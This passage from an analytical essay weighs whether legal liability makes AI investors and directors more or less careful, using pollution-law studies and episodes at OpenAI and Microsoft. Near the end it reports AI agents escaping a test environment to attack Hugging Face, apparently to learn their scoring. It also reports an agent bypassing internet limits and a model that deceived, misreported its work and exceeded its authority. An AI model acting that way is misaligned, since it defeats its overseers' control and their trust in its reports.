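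She ordered Meta to hand over the documents under an exception to legal privilege for advice that furthers a crime or fraud. But in the related federal litigation in California, the court ruled that the exception didn't cover certain documents about Meta's research on young users (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Peter Kang ruled that messages in which Meta's in-house lawyers urged changes to a slide deck were privileged, though Meta had to produce the original deck (Daily Journal, 2026, *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL*). If most judges agree with the California rulings, outsiders will rarely see this kind of advice, and it will be hard to say how common it is.

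A company may avoid research to escape criticism as well as lawsuits. 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* (2026) describes a 2021 email in which Mark Zuckerberg remarked that Apple "doesn't seem to study any of this stuff" and that this had "worked surprisingly well for them". He wrote it after a newspaper revealed what Meta knew about Instagram's effects on teenage girls, and he was complaining about criticism, not damages. Zuckerberg, who controls Meta, might have wanted less research even if nobody could sue. This fits Ramakrishnan's view that market pressure creates much of the incentive and tort law adds to it.

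OpenAI faces claims based largely on its own monitoring. In February 2026 an 18-year-old allegedly killed two relatives at home and six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes complaints that allege OpenAI's automated system had flagged the suspect's ChatGPT account about eight months earlier, safety staff recommended telling the police, and leaders overruled them. OpenAI closed the account, but the suspect opened another.

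OpenAI's leaders had decided that the case didn't meet a "higher threshold" for reporting credible and imminent threats, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'* (2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the people making these decisions did prioritise safety and rejected the plaintiffs' claim about which executive was responsible. Altman, also a defendant, apologised publicly for OpenAI's failure to alert the police.

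If OpenAI had never scanned the account, the plaintiffs would have lacked their most damaging evidence, so a company worried about liability might scan less. OpenAI instead committed to notifying the authorities of credible threats, according to Moon (2026), *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. OpenAI could hardly have announced that it would stop scanning while under so much public attention, so its response doesn't show what a less visible company would do. Still, the case suggests that liability for ignoring a known danger can discourage a company from looking for dangers but give it a strong reason to act on any it finds.

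The oversight duty partly offsets the incentive to avoid learning about risks, because it penalises directors who have no reporting system. Leaving warnings out of the minutes doesn't reliably protect directors either. Ramakrishnan writes that AI developers lack the regulatory scrutiny that encourages other manufacturers to test and disclose. That may understate the effect of California's SB 53, under which directors receive staff warnings every quarter, though developers still write their own safety frameworks.

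The duty still sets a low minimum. A board can meet it with a quarterly report that isn't designed to find the worst problems. The duty also doesn't apply to the people who manage an investor's stake, so they can leave the questions to the directors and avoid learning the answers.

### Whether liability adds much to what backers already risk

Some sceptics think investor liability won't matter much in the worst accidents. A developer that caused a catastrophe would lose its customers and its reputation, and a large backer could lose hundreds of billions of dollars in shares, so the backer already has a strong reason to prevent one. In the example, damages of $20.25 billion add only about 9 percent to the $216 billion the investor would lose anyway.

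If every owner is liable, the sceptics are largely right, because the extra damages would rarely change a large investor's decision about a safety measure. They are wrong if only investors that intervene are liable, because an investor then weighs its expected damages against the $162 million net gain from one safety measure rather than against its whole stake. Expected damages too small to make an investor intervene under the first rule can therefore be large enough to deter it from intervening under the second.

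The argument also assumes that the decision-maker has a lot of money in the company. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake, so *sV* is zero for them. If they could owe damages only for intervening, they would have a financial reason to stay out and none to step in. They would have to act out of duty or concern for the public, which is presumably why Anthropic wanted trustees of that kind. Outside directors may own some shares, but often too few for the developer's survival to matter much to their finances.

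Liability matters more in smaller accidents. Suppose an accident causes $12 billion of harm and lowers the developer's value by 2 percent, or $16 billion. A 27 percent owner would lose $4.32 billion on its shares. If it also had to pay for all the harm, its loss would rise to $16.32 billion, almost four times as much. Damages could substantially affect how such an owner treats a flaw that might injure hundreds of people without threatening the company's survival.

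Lawsuits can also affect investors indirectly, through their reputations. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that companies fear the reputational damage from a lawsuit more than the payment itself, which partly supports the sceptics because the money matters less. But a plaintiff who has to prove negligence will look for evidence of what happened inside the company. In the *Raine* case, for example, the parents allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. If such a search revealed that an investor had approved the shorter schedule, the investor's reputation could suffer badly even if it never paid damages. The investor could also avoid that embarrassment by never discussing the schedule.

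The sceptical argument is weakest when a developer is already in trouble. A company that has caused an enormous accident may wait years for a court to decide what it owes. Ramakrishnan warns that in the meantime it might "gamble for resurrection" by taking further risks that could earn enough to keep it in business. If the pending claims cut the total value of its shares to $100 billion, a 27 percent owner would save only $54 million on average from the longer test and still bear $270 million of its cost, so that owner would rather release the next model early. A negligence standard might restrain the developer somewhat, since reckless behaviour before the trial could turn the jury against it, but its owners would still have less to lose from a second accident than they had from the first.

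## What happened in other industries when owners' liability changed

In the 1990s, American courts and Congress twice changed who pays to clean up polluted land, and each change was larger in some states than in others. Economists have used those differences to compare factories whose owners or lenders had less to lose from pollution after the change with factories where little changed. If liability mostly makes investors careful, pollution should rise once the law protects them, but if it mostly deters them from getting involved, pollution could fall because they can now do so safely.

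Both changes concerned Superfund, the 1980 federal cleanup law at issue in *Bestfoods*. Under this law, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can clean up a contaminated site and bill the companies responsible, or order them to do the work. A company can be liable even if it was careful, and it can owe the whole cost, with no maximum. The average cleanup costs $43 million (Akey and Appel, 2020, *The Limits of Limited Liability*). The company that ran the site has often gone bankrupt by the time of the cleanup, so the EPA looks for a parent company or a bank that can pay.

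### Parent companies after *Bestfoods*

Until the Supreme Court decided *Bestfoods* in 1998, a parent company's liability for its subsidiary's pollution depended on where the subsidiary's factory stood. Some federal appeals courts held a parent liable if it had the power to control the subsidiary, and others if it actually ran the subsidiary's affairs. The rest required a plaintiff to pierce the corporate veil. After *Bestfoods*, a parent anywhere in the country was liable only if a court pierced the veil or the parent helped run the polluting facility itself. Parents therefore gained protection in roughly half the country, and little changed elsewhere.

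Akey and Appel used the EPA's records of toxic releases from 1994 to 2003 for factories owned by 6,953 parent companies. They measured how much ground pollution changed after 1998 in the states where parents gained protection, and subtracted the change in the other states. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes national trends and any permanent difference between factories. In their main tests they also compared factories with the same parent, and factories that used the same chemicals.

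Ground pollution rose by 5 to 9 percent relative to the comparison factories in the five years after the ruling. The percentage is approximate because nearly 85 percent of the records show no ground pollution. Zero has no logarithm, so the economists added one pound to every figure before taking logs. Their estimate combines factories that dumped more with factories that started dumping, and it doesn't translate directly into tons of waste. The estimated rise was similar among factories that were already polluting the ground in 1997.

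The factories weren't producing more or hiring more people. They changed their equipment or production process to prevent pollution at a rate about 16 percent below average. Cheaper measures, such as better record-keeping and maintenance schedules, didn't decline. It seems that parent companies with less to lose cut back on expensive prevention.

The main threat to this conclusion is that the courts didn't choose their rules at random, so something else might have raised pollution in the same states after 1998, such as a local economic boom or a more relaxed state regulator. Akey and Appel's best evidence against this is that pollution didn't rise at factories with no parent company, which a boom would also have affected. Air and water pollution, which Superfund cleanups seldom involve, showed no reliable change either. The result also held when they compared only neighboring states, and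 when they left out each appeals court's territory in turn.

To check whether parent companies had just moved polluting work to factories in the states with new protection, the economists added up the pollution across each company's factories. They still found an increase. They could not rule out that weaker enforcement caused some of it, because the EPA may have stopped pursuing insolvent subsidiaries once it had little chance of holding their parent companies liable.

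The increase in pollution came from subsidiaries that paid their suppliers late. Those that paid promptly showed no reliable rise, which makes sense because a parent's liability matters only if the subsidiary can't pay. The ruling also seems to have made subsidiaries financially weaker. The share with a high-risk credit score rose by about one percentage point, from an average of 4.3 percent. Parents may have left less money in them, or the extra pollution may have led to more fines. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), whom Akey and Appel mention, argued that the prospect of very large damages encourages companies to hand the dangerous part of their production to separate firms.

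*Bestfoods* gave parent companies two reasons to do less about pollution. They expected to pay for fewer accidents, and staying out of their subsidiaries' waste handling became the surest way to avoid paying for any. Akey and Appel's data can't separate the effects of the two.

### Private-equity owners and legal risk

Private-equity funds usually buy control of a company, manage it for some years and then sell it, so they have both the power to change how it operates and a large stake in the sale price. Bellon's *Does Private Equity Ownership Make Firms Cleaner?* compared oil and gas companies before and after such funds bought them, and estimated that toxic pollution fell by 70 percent.

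That figure may be so large partly because funds choose what they buy. A fund may look for a badly run company with obvious waste, and such a company might have improved under any new owner. A better test would use a change in legal risk that the fund didn't choose.

The published version of *Does Private Equity Ownership Make Firms Cleaner?* (2025) examines a legal change that reduced environmental liability risks for projects on federal land. Companies backed by private equity polluted more once that risk was low, but polluted less where they faced large potential liabilities. Owners with the same desire for profit could thus make a company cleaner or dirtier, depending on how much pollution was likely to cost it. The main remaining doubt is whether projects on federal land also differed in other relevant ways at the time.

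In an earlier version of the paper, Bellon found that after the legal risk fell, pollution rose only where the fund was still far from selling the company. One explanation is that a buyer can inspect an oil field and will pay less if it is dirty, which gives a fund about to sell a reason to limit pollution, even though owners about to sell usually have less reason to prevent later accidents.

### The *Fleet Factors* ruling

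A bank resembles a minority investor more closely than a parent company does, because it normally can't choose the managers but can gain a lot of influence through the loan contract. The Superfund law exempted lenders from cleanup liability when they held a polluted property as collateral and did not participate in managing it, but it didn't define participation.

In May 1990, in *United States v. Fleet Factors*, the federal appeals court covering Alabama, Florida and Georgia read the exemption very narrowly. Fleet Factors, a finance company, had lent money to a cloth-printing business in Georgia that went bankrupt and left drums of toxic chemicals behind. The court said that a lender could be liable if its part in the borrower's financial management showed a "capacity to influence" how the borrower treated its waste, even if the lender had never used that influence.

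This worried banks because ordinary precautions could be used as evidence against them. Lenders often have the right to inspect a factory or require the borrower to obey environmental law, and each of those rights could help show a capacity to influence. Several courts elsewhere held lenders liable only if they helped run the business.

In 1992, the EPA tried to reassure banks with a rule that made lenders liable only if they actually participated in management. According to a 1993 ruling summarized by the Environmental Law Reporter (1993), the rule protected a lender that had considerable influence from outside, but not one that made decisions from within the factory's own hierarchy. In another case that year, the court found that a bank hadn't participated in management even though it had helped its borrower obtain new management and had two representatives on the borrower's board, according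 to the Environmental Law Reporter.

An appeals court in Washington struck down the EPA's rule in 1994, ruling that the agency had no authority to decide who was liable. Congress settled the question on 30 September 1996 with a law usually called the Lender Liability Act. It made a lender liable only if the lender took control of the borrower's environmental compliance or ran the business much as a manager would; "merely having the capacity to influence" the facility was no longer enough.

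The act also created a safe harbour, a list of things a lender can do without becoming liable. A lender can write environmental conditions into a loan, inspect the site, give advice and require the borrower to clean up a spill.

| Period | What could make a lender liable in Alabama, Florida and Georgia | What could make it liable elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| May 1990 to April 1992 | A capacity to influence waste handling | Usually, some actual part in running the business |
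| April 1992 to early 1994 | Actual participation, under the EPA's rule | The same |
| Early 1994 to September 1996 | A capacity to influence, once the rule had gone | Usually, some actual part in running the business |
| After September 1996 | Control of environmental compliance or of the business | The same |

### What the banks said and did

Lenders predicted almost immediately that they would cut back on lending. The Christian Science Monitor's *Courts* reported in June 1990 that they expected loans to gas stations, plant nurseries and small manufacturers to become more expensive or unavailable. Sive, Paget & Riesel's *Managing Lender Liability* reports that a petition for Supreme Court review of *Fleet Factors* said banks would become reluctant to lend even to borrowers without obvious environmental problems.

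The risk of liability for cleanups seems to have led some lenders to restrict credit. Healy's *Broader Shield Is Sought Against Cleanup Liability* described early results from an American Bankers Association survey. Of 7,041 lenders that responded, 63 percent had rejected loan applications for fear of liability for hazardous waste. More than 275 had abandoned collateral because foreclosing might have left them responsible for a cleanup. Oliver Ireland, a lawyer for the Federal Reserve, told Congress that lenders reacted by curtailing credit and so did not "incur a lot of liability cases".

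The association was lobbying for protection when it published those figures, and a lender that had turned down one gas station in ten years would count among the 63 percent. An insurer reported something similar from a much smaller survey. Of 30 commercial mortgage firms, 40 percent had backed out of a deal at the last moment over cleanup costs, according to American Banker's *Environmental Risk Real to Mortgage Banks*. The insurer sold environmental cover, so it also had an interest in the answer.

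Critics thought the banks were exaggerating. Multinational Monitor (1991), a magazine that campaigned against corporate abuses, reviewed the latest annual reports of the twenty largest bank holding companies and found that none disclosed a significant environmental liability. But Ireland's remark would explain that result, since a bank that refuses risky loans has no liabilities to disclose. The average cleanup, which the EPA then estimated would cost $25 million, might also be too small for a giant bank to mention.

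The better evidence on lending comes from borrowers. The Small Business Administration's *The Impact of Environmental Liability on Access to Capital for Small Business* (1996) summarized a survey of 1,322 small firms. More than one in ten of those that had applied for a loan said environmental liability had been an obstacle. Firms with more environmental risk were more likely to have at least one lender turn them down, but they were not significantly less likely to get the full amount they wanted, probably because another lender said yes. Manufacturers were an exception and had more trouble.

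The survey can't show how many firms never applied because they expected a refusal, although riskier firms that hadn't sought a loan mentioned liability more often. It also didn't isolate the effect of *Fleet Factors*, because firms described every kind of environmental cost, and almost half of those with a problem blamed the cost of complying with regulations.

The regional results give reason to doubt that *Fleet Factors* itself caused a severe credit shortage. The ruling was binding in three states, all in the Small Business Administration's eight-state southeastern region. In that region and five others, no more than 4 percent of firms reported a barrier, compared with at least 15 percent in each of the remaining four.

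Banks also got more involved in managing borrowers' environmental risks. Of the firms that reported a barrier, more than 22 percent complained about the cost of environmental inspections banks had demanded, slightly more than the share that complained of an outright refusal. Fleet itself became the first bank to require real estate borrowers to buy environmental insurance, according to American Banker's *Fleet's Liability Fight Keeps Breaking New Ground*. A lawyer quoted in the article had noticed banks moving from refusing to foreclose towards asking how to price the risk.

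So the ruling probably led some lenders to avoid some borrowers and others to look more closely at the borrowers they kept. Loan surveys can't show which response affected pollution more.

### Pollution after the safe harbour

Bellon (2021), in *Fresh Start or Fresh Water*, treated the 1996 act as a natural experiment because it removed much more liability from lenders in Alabama, Florida and Georgia than from lenders elsewhere. He followed 3,400 factories from 1992 to 1999 and compared how pollution changed at the 250 in those three states with how it changed at the rest.

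Bellon found that pollution of the kind Superfund covers rose by about 13 percent in the three states relative to the rest. Production didn't change noticeably, and neither did air pollution, to which the act was irrelevant. There were good reasons to expect the covered pollution to fall instead. The safe harbour let banks inspect factories without fear of liability, and cheaper loans might have given borrowers more money for prevention. Pitchford's model, in which lender liability can cause more accidents by making loans expensive, also suggested a fall.

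The increase was larger among companies that were heavily in debt or closer to bankruptcy, where a lender would have had more power and more to fear. It was also larger for chemicals that cause cancer. Bellon concludes that banks had been pushing their borrowers to be careful and pushed less once the banks were no longer liable for the borrowers' waste. He inferred this from which factories changed, and didn't observe the conversations between banks and borrowers.

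Later work supports a similar account. The revised *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (2026) reports that lenders with more liability charged borrowers more, which gave the borrowers a financial reason to be careful. These lenders may also have monitored borrowers by making shorter loans, since borrowers then had to satisfy the bank more often to renew. The estimated drop in investment in pollution prevention is 14.7 percent in the revision, compared with 36.6 percent in the 2021 draft. Both versions find a drop, but the estimates differ too much to rely on the exact numbers.

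The draft's finding that factories became more likely to break environmental rules is more doubtful. The increase is 17.54 percent in the abstract but 21.2 percent in the main text, and the estimate turns negative when Bellon leaves out his adjustments for trends over time. The pollution estimate is stronger evidence because it stayed positive with every combination of adjustments he tried.

The main threat to this finding is that only one appeals court had adopted the "capacity to influence" test. Anything else that happened in its three states around 1996 would look like an effect of the act, and the usual statistical measures of confidence are unreliable with a single affected region. Bellon checked twelve measures of state taxes, economic growth and public finances and found no divergence that would explain the result. These checks help, but they can't rule out a change that none of the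 twelve would capture, such as a new approach at a state environmental agency.

The legal history also makes the timing of Bellon's result harder to interpret. If lenders had trusted the EPA's 1992 rule, they should have relaxed in the Southeast two years before the rule was struck down, yet Bellon found no sign of a different trend there before 1995. Perhaps lenders didn't trust the rule, because states and chemical manufacturers challenged it immediately. *Bestfoods* then loosened parents' liability in the same three states in 1998. That may have added to the pollution Bellon measured in 1999, but it can't explain the whole rise, because pollution was already increasing by 1997. Akey and Appel's finding doesn't depend on the lender law either, because it holds when they leave out those three states.

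This is the closest test of whether investors retreat when influence creates liability, and the result goes against the strong form of that theory. Protecting lenders from liability when they inspected factories did not make the factories cleaner on balance, apparently because removing lenders' fear of a cleanup bill had more effect than freeing them to ask questions.

But the law facing an AI backer differs from *Fleet Factors*, under which a bank with influence over a borrower was exposed to liability whether or not it used that influence. Once it had made the loan, the bank therefore had good reason to use its influence well. It could avoid the exposure only by refusing the loan or giving up its contractual rights. A cloud company that sends engineers to review a developer's tests can avoid liability much more easily, by withdrawing the engineers and keeping its shares. None of these studies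 measures how investors behave when helping with safety is the main thing that makes them liable.

### From polluted land to AI developers

The studies of parent companies apply best to xAI and Google DeepMind, because the EPA's records define a parent as a company with at least half the votes. SpaceX and Alphabet can order their AI businesses to run a test and can decide how much money to leave in them. Microsoft and Amazon are more like the lenders Bellon studied. They have less formal control, but a developer may depend on their computing power much as a heavily indebted factory depended on its bank.

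Pollution is far easier to observe than AI risk. Factories report how many pounds of each chemical they release every year, and their owners know roughly what a cleanup costs. In 1997, 48 percent of the listed parents in Akey and Appel's sample were already disclosing a cleanup. These companies accounted for most of the response to *Bestfoods*, while parents that disclosed none showed no reliable increase in pollution. Those parents may have had less pollution to worry about. But owners who have never had to pay for harm may also give liability less thought, and no AI backer appears to have had to pay yet.

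Small accidents could partly make up for the lack of experience. Bellon describes theoretical work in which a lender can reduce the chance of a disaster by rewarding care and punishing carelessness after minor spills. This works only if the borrower cannot hide the minor spills and the precautions that prevent them also prevent the disaster.

OpenAI's reported losses of control during testing might be the equivalent of minor spills. A backer could make its next payment depend on how many such losses occur, but the developer counts them and would then have a reason to count fewer. The second condition is also doubtful, because better network isolation would stop many ordinary escapes but do nothing about a model that has learned to deceive the people monitoring it.

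The rise in pollution came mainly from subsidiaries and parents in poor financial health. Anthropic is rich enough to pay for a moderate accident, so making Amazon liable as well would probably do little to prevent one. The pollution evidence is more relevant to a small developer with a rich backer, or to an accident too large for any developer to pay for. Akey and Appel mention three chemical and mining companies that went bankrupt facing Superfund claims of $2.1 billion to $4.8 billion, of which the EPA recovered a fraction.

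Superfund is also harsher than most of the laws that could apply to AI investors, since the EPA doesn't have to prove carelessness and can order a cleanup without waiting for a jury. If owners of polluting factories changed their behaviour by only 5 to 13 percent when that threat weakened, a vaguer threat might affect AI investors less.

A modest effect could still be valuable. Suppose liability for owners reduced the chance of an AI accident by 7 percent, from 1 percent to 0.93 percent. That reduction would be worth $70 million if the accident would cause $100 billion of harm, and $7 billion if it would cause $10 trillion. No pollution study shows that AI developers would respond to the same degree, and most of the danger would remain even if they did.

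These changes in the law applied to companies and didn't alter directors' duties, so they can't show whether a director who fears an oversight suit demands more safety reports. The closest evidence on individual decision-makers is Akey and Appel's comparison of executives' pay. Pollution rose mainly at companies whose top executives' pay increased with swings in the share price, as the value of stock options does. How closely their pay followed the share price itself made little difference. The companies where pollution rose most also differed from the others in ways besides pay, so pay may not be the cause. If it is, an AI developer that pays its leaders heavily in options may get less caution from them than one that pays them in ordinary shares, regardless of how much its investors could owe.

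## What investors and boards at AI developers have done

There are too few frontier AI developers to repeat the pollution studies on them. But evidence from one long trial and a series of accidents, including text messages sent minutes apart, shows how their backers and directors behaved in a handful of episodes. Fear of a lawsuit comes up in some of these episodes, most clearly in November 2023, when people used that fear to pressure directors who had just intervened.

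### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Four directors made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. Confino (2023) explained in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* that they didn't need any investor's permission.

Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI but had no seat on its board. GeekWire reports, based on more than 200 court documents, that Microsoft's 2019 agreement with OpenAI gave it an effective veto over "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure and any merger or dissolution. The veto did not help Microsoft when the board fired Sam Altman. OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, called Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, ten to fifteen minutes before the directors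 told Altman of the decision.

The directors said publicly only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. According to Robison's *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (2023), Toner told the Wall Street Journal that the problem was a lack of trust, not AI safety. But directors can't oversee safety if they can't trust what executives tell them, and California Insider lists safety protocols among the board's concerns. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) describes Toner's trial testimony that she and McCauley found out about ChatGPT's release from screenshots.

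Within days of Altman's firing, some investors were exploring a suit against OpenAI's board, according to Reuters' *OpenAI investors considering suing the board after CEO's abrupt firing* (2023). Mathews (2023), in *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table*, wrote that venture firms were keeping that option open in case Altman didn't return. The law professors Reuters consulted were sceptical. Minor Myers thought nobody was quite in the position of an injured investor, because the nonprofit controlled the business. Paul Weitzel said investors would have a "weak case", since boards can dismiss founders even if the decision turns out badly.

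Toner says an OpenAI lawyer, whom she didn't name, also pressured her by telling her that the dismissal might bring down the company and that she would breach her fiduciary duties unless she resigned at once. The legal argument looks doubtful, because Toner owed her duties to a charity with a mission. She replied that even the company's destruction might be consistent with that mission.

Legal caution may have weakened the directors in another way. They followed legal advice to keep their public statement short, according to a New Yorker article copied on Readwise. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* recounts that Murati and other executives then gave them 30 minutes to explain themselves or resign, or else the executive team would quit. Most of OpenAI's roughly 700 employees threatened to leave. A fuller explanation might have won some of them over, but it could also have given Altman grounds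 to sue.

Microsoft meanwhile made it easy for the staff to leave OpenAI. Over the weekend, its lawyers prepared a new subsidiary that could hire Altman and his colleagues, at an estimated cost of $25 billion. Nadella later testified that he would have preferred not to hire them, but that the worst outcome would have been if they joined a competitor. By Tuesday night, OpenAI had announced Altman's return and a new board.

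Microsoft's executives had spent part of that day discussing possible directors with Altman. Nadella objected to Diane Greene and Bing Gordon because of their ties to Google and Amazon, and suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who later joined the board. He testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his advice. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of the people he suggested had a background in safety, Nadella said he didn't think safety was the problem, according to GeekWire. He wanted a board mature enough to make sure OpenAI didn't "blow up".

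Money and competition explain nearly everything Microsoft did that week. GeekWire reported from the trial that Microsoft's president and top lawyer, Brad Smith, had sent its board a memo in January 2023 projecting a $92 billion return on the $13 billion investment. In the reported messages, Smith worries that one proposed director is too "mercurial", and nobody mentions what Microsoft might owe if one of OpenAI's models hurt someone. This is only modest evidence that they weren't thinking about such liability, because Musk's lawyers chose these exhibits to show Microsoft's influence over OpenAI, and a worry about injury claims would have been irrelevant to that.

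An outside inquiry into the allegations against Altman produced no written report, according to Tech Brew's summary of the New Yorker article. Lawyers sometimes prefer an oral report because opponents in a lawsuit can't demand a copy of it, but OpenAI could also have wanted to avoid embarrassment.

### The joint review of new models

Microsoft had taken a much more direct role in safety in 2021, two years before the crisis, when it and OpenAI created the Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft (2023) described the board in a statement for the British government's AI safety summit. The companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release. Their staff then documented for the board how they had tested the model and reduced its risks. The board reviewed GPT-4 and other models, and Microsoft separately reviewed its own products that used them.

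By approving releases, Microsoft gave plaintiffs an argument that it took part in any harm that followed, and the Adams estate now makes that argument about GPT-4o. An investor that cared mainly about avoiding liability would have been unlikely to volunteer for that role, although such a suit probably seemed remote in 2021. Microsoft also sells products built on OpenAI's models and could be sued over those products whether or not it reviewed the models, so it had reason to check them as a seller as well as an investor.

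In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users in India through Bing without the board's review or approval. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, citing the New Yorker, reports that OpenAI had advised against the test. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in Musk's lawsuit that this model posed no huge risk, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She objected to skipping the review because the companies needed to get used to following their safety process before the models became more powerful.

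OpenAI's directors had trouble finding out what the joint board had approved. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Toner learned that the joint board had cleared only one of three enhancements to GPT-4, and Altman hadn't told the directors about the Indian test. Murati said in a deposition that Altman had once incorrectly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*.

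If Murati is right, a lawyer's approval was enough to get a model past the safety reviewers, or at least Altman expected her to believe it was. That would give the lawyers considerable power over safety, but it doesn't show whether they used it to avoid damages. In the Indian test, the backer skipped the review, reportedly against the developer's advice, which weakens the hope that a rich backer will restrain a developer.

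### Microsoft's observer seat

After Altman's surprise dismissal, Microsoft wanted to know more about what OpenAI's board was doing. *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance* (Jones, 2023) quotes Nadella as saying that "surprises are bad". At the end of November, *OpenAI’s ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company’s rivals* (Meyer, 2023) cited reports that the enlarged board would have no seats for Microsoft or other investors. Microsoft still pushed for a seat and got a non-voting one, according to *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (Axios, 2024).

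Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, with immediate effect. Its deputy general counsel, Keith Dolliver, wrote the letter giving up the seat, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft steps back from OpenAI board, will no longer hold observer seat*. Microsoft said it no longer needed an observer because OpenAI's board had made "significant progress" over the previous eight months.

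Competition authorities in Brussels, London and Washington were looking into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI when Microsoft gave up its board seat. Redmond Channel Partner's *Antitrust Worries Pull Microsoft from OpenAI's Board* (2024) says the move was probably meant to reassure them. ABC News' *Microsoft quits OpenAI board seat* and Fortune's *Microsoft and Apple abandon board roles at OpenAI* (2024) also link it to the scrutiny. Apple gave up a role at the same time, which supports this reading because Apple had not spent eight months observing improvements in OpenAI's governance. But the reporters inferred the connection, and Microsoft may have left because it had got what it wanted from the seat.

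If the reporters are right, this is the clearest known case of legal exposure making an AI backer less involved, but the exposure was to competition law. A competition authority may object to an investor's influence however the investor uses it, and can try to change or undo a partnership worth tens of billions of dollars. A backer might fear injury claims much less, because they arise only after harm and usually depend on what the investor did.

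Microsoft also lost little influence by giving up its observer seat. It kept its veto over changes to OpenAI's structure, and OpenAI needed its consent for the 2025 restructuring. It is also unclear whether the move weakened safety oversight, since no account of the seat describes Microsoft's observer raising a safety concern.

By 2026 Microsoft was stressing its distance from OpenAI. Its lawyers reminded the jury that much of the fight between Musk and Altman came before its involvement, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that Microsoft had "zero voting rights". Microsoft was accused of helping someone else's breach and had reason to play down its role, so these statements aren't good evidence of how it behaved before it was sued.

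### What the safety committee and the trust have decided

Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, testified that the committee had requested delays. His testimony is still the best evidence that a board-level body has slowed a frontier model, but he gave too few details to show whether the members were thinking about the danger to the public, OpenAI's reputation or their own position.

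Fear of paying damages seems an unlikely motive, because an attorney general, the most likely plaintiff, would probably want better conduct more than money. The attorneys general may instead have influenced the committee by insisting on its powers before they let the restructuring close.

The known decisions of Anthropic's trust are board appointments. In May 2025, for example, it appointed Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. Outsiders can learn little from these appointments about whether the trustees have ever asked Anthropic to delay a model. The trustees could make such a request privately, and it would probably become public only through a lawsuit, a leak or a trustee who chose to talk.

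### The Hugging Face attack and the pauses

From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack in August. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, it reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently in large part to learn how the test would score them.

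OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on models meant for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. On 20 September, another agent got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI then announced a much wider pause covering the training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

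On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and telling users about its work.

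The published explanation came from Jain, who is a manager. Neither Rai nor Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* describes a demand from a director, an investor or an insurer. The evidence therefore slightly favors the view that management made the decision. But the safety committee had the power to stop the release, and managers might have withdrawn the model because they expected the committee to stop it.

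OpenAI had several motives that had nothing to do with damages:

- **Revenue.** Businesses won't pay much for an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misdescribes what it did. OpenAI had also introduced two other GPT-6 models the week before and promised more, so holding back one model may not have cost it many sales.
- **Reputation.** The announcement came a day before OpenAI's developer conference, and two months of stories about escaped agents had preceded it.
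- **Regulators.** Government officials were calling for stronger oversight, and Altman had just endorsed Anthropic's call to slow development.
- **The share offering.** If OpenAI lists its shares in 2027, an accident shortly beforehand could ruin the sale. A long delay to its best models could also lower the price, so this motive might work in either direction.
- **Staff.** Employees may have wanted the pauses, but the accounts of the Astra decision don't mention any pressure from them. In 2023 their pressure had mostly helped to reverse the board's intervention.

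Legal risk could also have influenced the decision. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, so OpenAI's lawyers must have been considering possible claims by July. If the standard that Astra failed to meet was in OpenAI's published safety framework, releasing the model could have violated SB 53. California sued seven weeks after the decision, too late to have caused it, but OpenAI may have expected a suit.

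Anthropic's response helps a little in choosing among these motives. Its Claude models got into outside systems during tests in four incidents, and like OpenAI it stopped some external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Anthropic was preparing for a share sale that autumn, while OpenAI's was at least a year away. Both companies paused after their own agents had caused trouble, so the incidents probably explain the pauses better than either company's plans to sell shares.

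### A board committee and an outside auditor

The next day, 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's term for AI). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord covers companies that train and deploy frontier models, and those companies' investors made no commitments as investors.

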